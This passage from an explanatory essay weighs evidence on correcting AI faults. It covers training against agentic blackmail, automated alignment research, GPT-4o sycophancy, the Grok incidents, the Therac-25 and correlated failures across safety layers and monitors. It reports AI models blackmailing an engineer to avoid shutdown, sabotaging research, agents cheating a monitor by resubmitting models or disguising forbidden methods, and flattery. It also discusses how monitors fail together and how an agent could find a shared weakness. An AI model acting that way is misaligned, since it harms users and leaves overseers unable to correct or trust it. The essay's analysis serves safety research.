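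A test that looks inside the network wouldn't depend on finding the right prompt. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns of internal activity in misaligned models and could change the models' behaviour by altering those patterns. The newer experiments traced the pattern to a few components that recur in all three models, and activity copied from one model could partly replace activity in another. If the pattern remained after a correction, researchers would have reason to suspect concealment. But the substitution was only partial, so a model could keep the fault in a form that the known pattern doesn't capture. The pattern's absence shouldn't count as proof of removal until researchers have checked the method on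 models with known hidden faults.

### Training that reached further

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a more hopeful case. In a fictional scenario where an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero.

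Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer account also called *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem to Claude 4's safety training, in which nearly all the examples were chats where the model used no tools. Such examples had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally. Safety training relies on good behaviour carrying over when developers connect a model to new software, and training on short exchanges does little to shape what the model does over long ones.

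To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated scenarios similar to the tests they used. In each scenario, an agent could have reached its goal by unethical means but didn't. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained why the agent refused, the rate fell to about 3%.

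Neither figure is strong evidence about other situations, because the examples resembled the tests so closely. The researchers therefore built a different set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This set contained no agents, and the largest set of lookalike scenarios had 28 times as much text, but it worked about as well on the three tests and better on a broader automated audit. The results depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate went back up to 19%.

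Anthropic's released models also show this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't seen those scenarios. A blackmail rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model trained this way will behave well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. More generally, penalising the visible signs of a fault can make the fault harder to detect.

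Teaching principles also worked when the training material looked nothing like the tests. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on identical safety examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. This supports the worry that examples alone don't determine which rule a model learns, but it also gives developers a way to influence the result.

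All of these experiments come from people working with Anthropic, and most used Anthropic's own models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

Theory gives some reason to expect safe behaviour to spread less easily than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied a simple mathematical model of a controller steering a system, with and without a requirement to withstand the worst disturbances. They compared how sharply the best behaviour can change when the task changes slightly. In many cases it changes more sharply with the safety requirement, so examples from some tasks are less informative about the next one. For the folder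 agent, for example, restarting a stalled program is much the same job in any company, but doing it safely depends on whose files are on the disk.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained a simulated drone and a small language model that handled customer records to imitate either a careful teacher or a careless one. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the careful one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. These were small systems that learned only by imitation, and Kutasov's results suggest that explaining the reasons for an action may help where copying it doesn't. Still, the experiments undercut the assumption that an agent able to do a new job will also be able to do it safely.

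### Correcting ten known faults automatically

The strongest evidence for trained-in corrections comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and testing one training method after another. The agents succeeded on all ten faults. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already reduced several such faults with little human help.

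Chen and colleagues took some care over what counted as success. Each fault had three to five public tests, and the score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *k* shares together and takes the *k*th root. A method with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tests scores 0.43, where an ordinary average would give 0.63. If any test doesn't improve at all, the whole score is zero. This makes it hard to succeed by patching only one test. The agents never saw the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

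For every fault, the researchers found that the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents knew nothing about. The methods selected for further checks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Models corrected with these methods also did better than uncorrected ones in nearly all of the audits in which another AI system invented new situations to bring out the fault. However, working towards a single test didn't produce a correction that generalised. Varied examples seem to matter here as much as they did in Anthropic's work.

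The agents also outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that they achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for the humans. The 28 humans each had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat.

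The corrections probably also made the models worse at following instructions. All ten corrected models did worse on a test of this ability, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten models dropped by chance. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around 11 points.

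A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, while a few had tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest mistakes. Where people can't easily judge the work, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't safe. Public tests with clear scores reduce this danger, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose these ten faults.

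In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the main experiment. The researchers did reject methods that made the model more aware of tests, which guards against one form of concealment.

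None of this work tested unforeseen faults. Chen and colleagues deliberately limited their further tests to the same fault and mechanism in new situations. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems, and didn't expect a correction for one to fix the other. The audits invented new situations, but the auditor knew which fault to look for, and the conversations lasted at most five turns. The study also leaves open whether the corrections would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a broader claim than the later title, which covers only faults that researchers have already described well.

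Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards if a fault has no test. They suggest training a system to forecast new faults from those of earlier models, and quickly turning the first few recorded examples of a fault into a test. Both would shorten the time between a fault's appearance and its correction. Researchers could train against nine of the ten faults and check whether the tenth changes too, to learn whether a correction reaches faults nobody had in mind.

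## Finding and fixing faults after they appear

Correcting a fault sooner prevents only the harm it would have gone on to do. How much that helps depends on how long faults go unnoticed and what happens the first time one appears. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues describe the stages of a security flaw, and most other faults go through similar ones. A developer releases software that contains the flaw. Someone, possibly an attacker, discovers it. The developer writes and releases a fix, and each user installs it, sometimes much later. Each system remains vulnerable until the fix is installed there, so a flaw can persist in some systems after it has been fixed in others.

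### What faster fixing can reduce

A simple measure of exposure is the number of new faults a year multiplied by the number of days each stays open. If an agent develops 10 new faults a year and each stays open for 30 days, exposure is 300 fault-days a year. Fixing each fault within 3 days would reduce exposure to 30 fault-days or fewer.

Some faults do their worst damage straight away, though. Let *N* be the number of new faults a year and *D* the days each stays open. Let *h* be the chance that an open fault causes serious harm on a given day, and *q* the chance that a fault does irreversible harm the first time it shows itself. The expected number of serious harms a year is then roughly

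*N* × (*hD* + *q*).

Suppose *N* is 10, *h* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 in 1,000. If faults stay open for 30 days, the expected total is 0.04 serious harms a year, or one every 25 years on average. At 3 days it is 0.013. Even if fixes were instant, it would be 0.01, or about a 1% chance of serious harm each year and just under 10% over a decade. Once fixes are fast enough, speeding them up further hardly reduces the total, and the developer has to lower *N* or *q* instead. For the agent in the shared folder, a nightly backup lowers *q*. More capable agents probably have a higher *q*, since they can do more before anyone checks.

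### Whether software runs out of flaws

Patching lowers the number of faults over time only if the supply of faults is limited and people remove them faster than they add new ones. Computer security has decades of records on this, and early studies of those records produced conflicting results.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government index of flaws to measure how quickly people found them in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If fixes were using up a limited supply of flaws, discoveries should have slowed as each version aged. He found no clear decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a decline. Pooling all the data, which he thought exaggerated the decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years. Severe flaws seemed, if anything, to run out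 slightly more slowly. He couldn't rule out that the supply of flaws was effectively endless.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, got a more encouraging result for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced each flaw back through the code to the version that introduced it, which Rescorla's index didn't allow. Over seven and a half years, people reported 87 flaws that had been in the code from the start of the study. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, which would leave roughly 40.

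Both results may be right, because the number of remaining flaws is most likely to fall where people search hard. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how much effort went into the search, so some of the fall in reported flaws could be because fewer people were looking. The search was also slow. Even among the original flaws that people did report, half took at least 2.6 years to find. Meanwhile, later versions had added another 53 known flaws.

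In a follow-up study, Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD kept getting more secure over 22 years, as did the web browser Firefox over nine, though newer code wasn't necessarily safer than old code. Firefox's flaws lasted less time on average than OpenBSD's, but that didn't make up for Firefox having nearly ten times as many for its size.

If a flaw goes unreported for 2.6 years and the fix then takes 30 days to write and install, cutting those 30 days to one shortens the total exposure by only 3%. But the days aren't equally dangerous, because a security flaw does no harm until someone finds it, and attacks usually surge after someone publishes it.

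Rescorla therefore asked whether publishing a fix does any good overall, given that attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and many users install fixes months late. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, *A* the damage they would do while only they knew of it, and *B* the damage after it becomes public. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *B*.

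If *A* is 20 and *B* is 100, *p* has to exceed 83%. Rescorla thought *p* was usually low, because different people search different parts of a program, and he suggested putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws.

AI systems that search code for flaws weaken Rescorla's case. Attackers and defenders can run similar tools on the same program, so they are more likely to find the same flaws, which raises *p*. A flaw that might once have stayed harmless for years becomes dangerous much earlier. AI can also raise *B* if attackers use it to work out a flaw from the published fix within hours while users still take weeks to install that fix. The delay in installing then matters far more than it did when Rescorla wrote. His recommendation to use automatic patching more widely has held up better than the rest of his case.

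### Learning from air crashes

Aviation became safe largely by learning from its failures. Fatal accidents per flight on large passenger jets have fallen by well over 90% since the early 1960s. Better engines, navigation and training account for part of this, but many of the better designs and procedures came out of accident investigations.

Air crash investigators had to learn how to find the faults behind crashes. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers modified them against every cause they thought plausible, and flights resumed in March. In April another Comet broke up. Investigators then pressurised a whole fuselage repeatedly in a water tank until it split, which showed that repeated flights had fatigued the metal. The earlier modifications hadn't fixed this. Designers could now build airframes to resist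 fatigue, and they applied the lesson to aircraft that hadn't crashed.

Aviation also learned to use failures that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from across the industry.

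This approach depends on crashes leaving wreckage and recordings, on investigators who work independently of the airline and the manufacturer, and on regulators who can order every operator of an aircraft type to make a repair. Learning this way also took decades, and thousands of people died in the accidents. The industry could survive that because each accident harmed only the people on board and sometimes people on the ground.

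### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how fixing faults goes wrong when these conditions are missing. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only 11 of the machines were in use. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had removed some of the independent hardware protection used in earlier models and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors.

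The first known victim, in Georgia, probably received at least one dose of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have done this, and its engineers told him it couldn't. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, a machine repeatedly stopped and displayed "no dose", so the operator kept pressing the key to proceed. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

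AECL couldn't reproduce the Hamilton failure, but suspected a faulty switch that sent the position of a turntable to the computer. It redesigned the switch system, added a software check, and told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It later admitted to the US regulator that it wasn't sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely. Canadian officials had asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after certain malfunctions. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could continue treatment from five to three.

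In December 1985, a modified Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. The staff investigated other possible causes, including her heating pad. Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who later explained that the claimed improvement had led them to rule out the machine. The patch had left the fault in place and made it harder to notice. AECL, the manufacturer, wrote to the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

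A machine in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before it gave a man a fatal overdose in March 1986. AECL's engineers tested it for a day, couldn't reproduce the error and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found no such problem, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Four days later, it fatally overdosed another patient. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error at will. It occurred when she corrected a prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineer, working more slowly, at first couldn't reproduce it.

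Finding that error didn't make the machine safe. In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima, and the patient died in April. In February AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse if the radiation reaches an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner point out that this circuit protects against a wide range of errors, known or unknown.

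Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it turned up didn't solve the machine's safety problems, and that in complex software "there will always be another bug". The case is strong evidence against guessing at a cause and announcing success, but weaker evidence against patching in general. A manufacturer that had shared its accident reports and taken them seriously might have found the errors after one or two injuries, though it would still have needed those injuries to start looking.

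### Correcting GPT-4o and Grok

Developers of AI models can act much faster than AECL did. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

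The GPT‑4o fault lasted less than a week, so it added few fault-days. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault had more chances to cause harm in those few days than the Therac-25 had in all its years of use. Restoring the old model also didn't undo anything people had done on the new model's advice.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tentative diagnosis was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched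 anyway. It later added such tests and said that worrying behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked fine.

OpenAI didn't need the diagnosis to recover quickly, because it still had the earlier model and could restore it whatever had gone wrong with the new one. This gives rolling back a big advantage over patching, but users lose whatever the update had improved, and it only works if the earlier version didn't have the same fault.

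xAI, which mostly corrected Grok by editing its instructions, had a harder year. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the line and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised edit, and promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes to them and monitor its answers around the clock.

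In July, Grok praised Hitler. This time xAI traced the behaviour to one of its own updates, which included instructions not to be afraid to offend and to match the tone of the posts Grok answered. The May safeguards were mainly meant to stop unauthorised edits, so they did little about an approved edit with unintended effects. xAI removed the instructions. Days later, when users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier episode and sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI edited the instructions again to address both this and Grok's tendency to look up Musk's opinions.

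Each of xAI's edits addressed the immediate fault, and some faults stopped. But the July failure left traces on the web that contributed to the next failure, which seldom happens with bugs in ordinary software such as a word processor.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

A programmer who changes one line of code can see exactly what changed, and the rest of the code stays the same. This narrows the search for side effects, although the new line may still interact badly with old ones. In a study of OpenBSD, at least 61% of the code was the same at the end as at the beginning, so what people had learned about that code was still useful.

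Further training can change weights throughout a model, so the developer has to test for side effects across everything the model does. In the experiment with ten automatically corrected faults, all ten models got worse at following instructions, even though most of the faults had nothing to do with that. Editing a system prompt doesn't change the weights and is easy to reverse, but a new sentence in the prompt can affect any conversation, and Grok's engineers couldn't tell from reading the sentence they added what it would do.

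It is also harder to confirm that the repair worked. Once Hager could trigger the Tyler error at will, AECL could trace the steps through the code and find the cause. A model may give a bad answer only once in 1,000 attempts at the same question, so confirming the repair takes thousands of good answers. Without a known cause, testers also can't be sure which other questions to try.

Faults in AI models are harder to find and fix than faults in conventional software, but the difference is one of degree. The code of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, was badly organised and nearly undocumented, and its errors were at first as hard to explain as any model's. Models are easier to fix in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can update every copy at once. It can't update copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

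### When fixing after failure works

Fixing faults after they appear can keep a system safe if people notice the faults, survive the first failures, find the causes and make repairs faster than the system changes. If any of these conditions isn't met, a term in the exposure formula stays high.

Failures are easiest to notice when they are common and unpleasant. If a system has hundreds of millions of users, a fault that appears in one conversation in a million will occur many times a day, and somebody will probably complain. People are much slower to report a failure that pleases them, as GPT-4o's flattery did, or one that looks like success, as when a machine displays "no dose". An agent that hides what it has done would be worse still, because the fault could go unfixed for as long as the agent kept it hidden.

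Fixing faults after they appear also requires that the first failure leave people able to respond. This holds for most office work that agents do. It also holds for aviation and medicine, where a failure can kill passengers or patients but the industry survives to fix the fault. It doesn't hold for a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Fast repairs don't lower *q*, so a developer can't cite a record of them as evidence that such a catastrophe is unlikely.

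Developers can sometimes remove a fault without knowing its cause by restoring an earlier model, as OpenAI did, but they then lose the new model's added abilities. To keep those abilities and remove the fault, they need to know what produced it. Otherwise they may change many things and miss the cause, as engineers did when they made fifty modifications to the Comet airliner without fixing its metal fatigue.

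If changes to a system add *a* faults a year, and people find and remove a fraction *f* of the existing ones each year, the number of faults settles at about *a*/*f*. The OpenBSD estimate implies that people found and removed roughly 14% of the remaining original flaws each year. At that rate, a system that gains 10 new faults a year ends up with about 70. If half the repairs only move the fault elsewhere, it ends up with about 140, and if the developer also doubles the pace of change, about 280.

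AI models change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, while half of OpenBSD's reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Heavy use should reveal a model's common faults much sooner, but rare ones may well carry over into later versions, which people will trust with more. Developers can slow the changes or speed up the search for faults, but a company competing on new abilities has a reason to prefer a faster search.

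One Therac case suggests a way to learn from failures that would otherwise do too much harm. Leveson and Turner report that an older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error that killed the two patients in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, as often as three times a week. This had happened ever since the centre got the machine, but nobody had traced the cause. After the Tyler deaths, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students were setting off the error by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. It did no harm because the Therac-20 still had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on. A second layer of protection can make a first failure survivable and give people something to investigate, but they still have to look for the cause.

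## How much protection several imperfect layers give

In Chicago, the Therac-20's circuits protected patients because they didn't rely on the faulty software. An extra layer adds less protection the more often it fails in the same circumstances as the others.

### When failures are unrelated

Suppose the company with the shared folder has three layers of protection against a destructive agent. It has trained the agent to ask before deleting anything, it runs a monitor that reads the agent's commands, and it keeps a nightly backup. Each layer fails one time in ten when the company needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is the product of the separate chances:

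0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. This is the product rule, and it explains much of the appeal of defence in depth. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in ten billion, while a single layer ten times as reliable as any of them would still fail one time in a hundred. No feasible amount of testing could confirm a rate of one in ten billion for a single layer, but a few dozen trials of each weak layer would roughly confirm its one in ten.

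The rule works only if the second layer still fails one time in ten when the first has failed. That is plausible for the backup, which copies files whatever they contain. It's less plausible for the monitor. If the agent took the measurement data for rubbish, a monitor built on the same model may well make the same mistake. In the worst case, where all ten layers fail in the same circumstances, the chance of total failure remains one in ten, the same as with a single layer.

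### Causes that strike every layer

A common-cause failure happens when one cause makes several layers fail. If the monitor and the permission system run on the same server, one crash can disable both. If one administrator account controls everything, including the backups, an agent that gains access to that account has bypassed every layer.

Reliability engineers often represent this with the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into a share β, which comes from causes that strike all the layers at once, and a remainder, which is independent. If each layer fails with probability *p*, then *n* layers all fail with a probability of about

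β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*.

Let *p* be 0.1 as before, and let β also be 0.1, so that nine failures in ten are still independent. For three layers, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107, which is more than ten times the figure from the product rule. Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the total can never fall below 0.01. Halving β reduces the total for three layers to about 0.006.

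Past a certain point, then, it's better to look for shared causes of failure than to add layers. The model doesn't identify these causes, though, and it needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long failure records, but nobody has such records for the controls around AI agents. A capable agent that searches for a way out could also raise β by finding the shared cause.

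### Situations that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together when nothing connects them, because some inputs are harder than others for all of them. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of this in 1985 for separately written programs, and their reasoning applies equally to safety layers.

Let θ be the chance that a layer fails in a given situation. Two layers built independently to the same standard both fail there with probability θ². Averaged over all situations, the chance that both fail is

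E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one situation to another. The first term is the product rule. The second is zero only if every situation is equally hard, and otherwise it makes joint failure more likely.

The effect can be very large. Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time in nine situations out of ten, and 91% of the time in the rest. For the folder agent, the hard tenth might be the tasks where a destructive command looks like routine cleanup. On average, each layer still fails one time in ten. The chance that two fail together is

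0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083,

so they fail together 8.3% of the time and not 1%. If the first layer has failed, the situation is probably one of the hard ones, and there the second layer is nearly useless too.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 | All fail, if a tenth of situations are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 7.5% |
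| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 3.9% |

In the last column extra layers keep helping, but so slowly that it takes 25 of them to get below 1%.

The outlook is better for layers that differ. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article on using AI to write, defend and test software, extends the formula to two layers with different weaknesses. If they fail with probabilities *b* and *t* in a given situation, they fail together with an average probability of

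E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the layers tend to be weak in the same situations and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately using different methods could in principle make it negative, so that two layers fail together less often than independent ones would. If the tenth of situations that is hard for one layer in the example didn't overlap with the tenth that is hard for the other, the two would fail together 0.19% of the time, about a fifth of the rate the product rule gives.

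A fairly poor layer can therefore add more protection than a good one. If the second layer fails 30% of the time in every situation, both layers fail together 3% of the time, compared with 8.3% if the second layer is like the first. Dung and Mai likewise think research should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if those techniques fail more often.

All these averages assume that situations occur at their ordinary rates. An attacker who can find the hard tenth of situations and stay there faces two layers that both fail 83% of the time. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, found that layers which had stopped known attacks did much worse against attacks designed for the whole set of layers. A highly capable agent that keeps searching for a way to finish its task could have a similar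 effect without intending harm.

### Programs written separately

Some engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. This should be very reliable if the teams make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The students had found the same parts of the job hard, and a later analysis traced most of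 the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. On a million new inputs, 27 of these programs made no errors. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. According to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), the statistical test used in both experiments is unreliable for failure rates this close to zero, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

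Programs still shared errors when they were written in different languages or by different agents. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs made errors, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle is much bigger than the second when the points form a long, flat triangle.

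Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have failed on less than one input per million. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. Still, the worst trio failed on only 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. This pattern looks a lot like the beta-factor model, since voting removed mistakes that one program made alone but not those that two of the three shared.

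A majority vote among three programs also protects less well than layers do, because two wrong programs are enough to defeat it. If each safety layer can stop an action on its own, all of them have to fail before harm results. However, each layer can also stop an action by mistake.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

One missile program from the 1980s is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in total. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed basic checks and compared which tests the others failed.

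If one program fails 3 of 10 tests and another fails 4, they would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its shared failures were above the number expected by chance. If the two programs in the example shared three failures, they would score 2.4. The average across all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. About 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases.

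These scores rise with the number of tests, so the second looks worse partly because there were about twice as many edge cases. Converting them roughly to correlations gives about 0.7 and 0.8, where 0 means unrelated failures and 1 means identical ones. The comparison also treats all tests of one type as equally hard, so some of the overlap may reflect hard tests more than similar models, as Eckhardt and Lee would expect. Whatever its cause, the overlap makes the programs less useful as backups for each other.

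The models themselves did matter, because programs from the same model overlapped more than programs from different ones. This shows in how much voting helped:

| Group of programs | Share of the possible gain from voting, 3 programs | 5 programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

The possible gain is how much voting would have improved results if failures had been independent. In absolute terms, the share of problems solved without an error rose from 88% for single programs to 91% for groups of five. Using different languages helped a little, but using different prompts hardly helped, even when one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A developer who gives the same model new instructions and counts it as a second reviewer has probably gained less than it seems.

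The gain depended heavily on which models were combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap of any two models, and groups of five programs from these two achieved 69% of the possible gain. But no combination beat the best model on its own. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed the basic checks, while the strongest pair solved 97%, because a vote can overrule a correct program.

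Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had made the same basic mistake of relying on the overall size of a grid and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. So layers can share a weakness even when their test results look different, and that weakness may show up only on a later input.

All this evidence comes from contest problems, and the twelve models didn't include the largest available. It is still unclear whether stronger models will be more alike, and there is evidence on both sides. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance. As Ghanem reports, they found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. They also found that a model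 acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If errors keep becoming more alike, a monitor built on one leading model will be a weaker check on another with each generation.

On the contest problems, by contrast, the strongest models' errors overlapped least with those of the other models, apparently because the strongest models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The two findings may be compatible, since strong models could differ from weak ones and still come to resemble each other. A developer would most likely pair two strong models.

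Overlap also matters when models check work. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that automated testing becomes less reliable when AI-generated code and its AI-generated tests aren't independent. A model that misinterprets what a program should do can write tests that accept code with the same mistake.

### Seven alignment methods and the conditions that defeat them

The programs in these experiments all did the same job, whereas developers choose safety measures partly because they do different jobs. Dung and Mai therefore compared the failure modes of seven methods for making AI systems safe. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing.

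Three of the methods fit easily into how developers already train models. Human feedback, the usual method, trains a model on people's ratings. In AI feedback, another model does the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will learn the intended behaviour better than the supervisor could demonstrate.

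The other four depart further from current practice. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity in the network that are associated with concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

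The table follows the published version of Dung and Mai's comparison.

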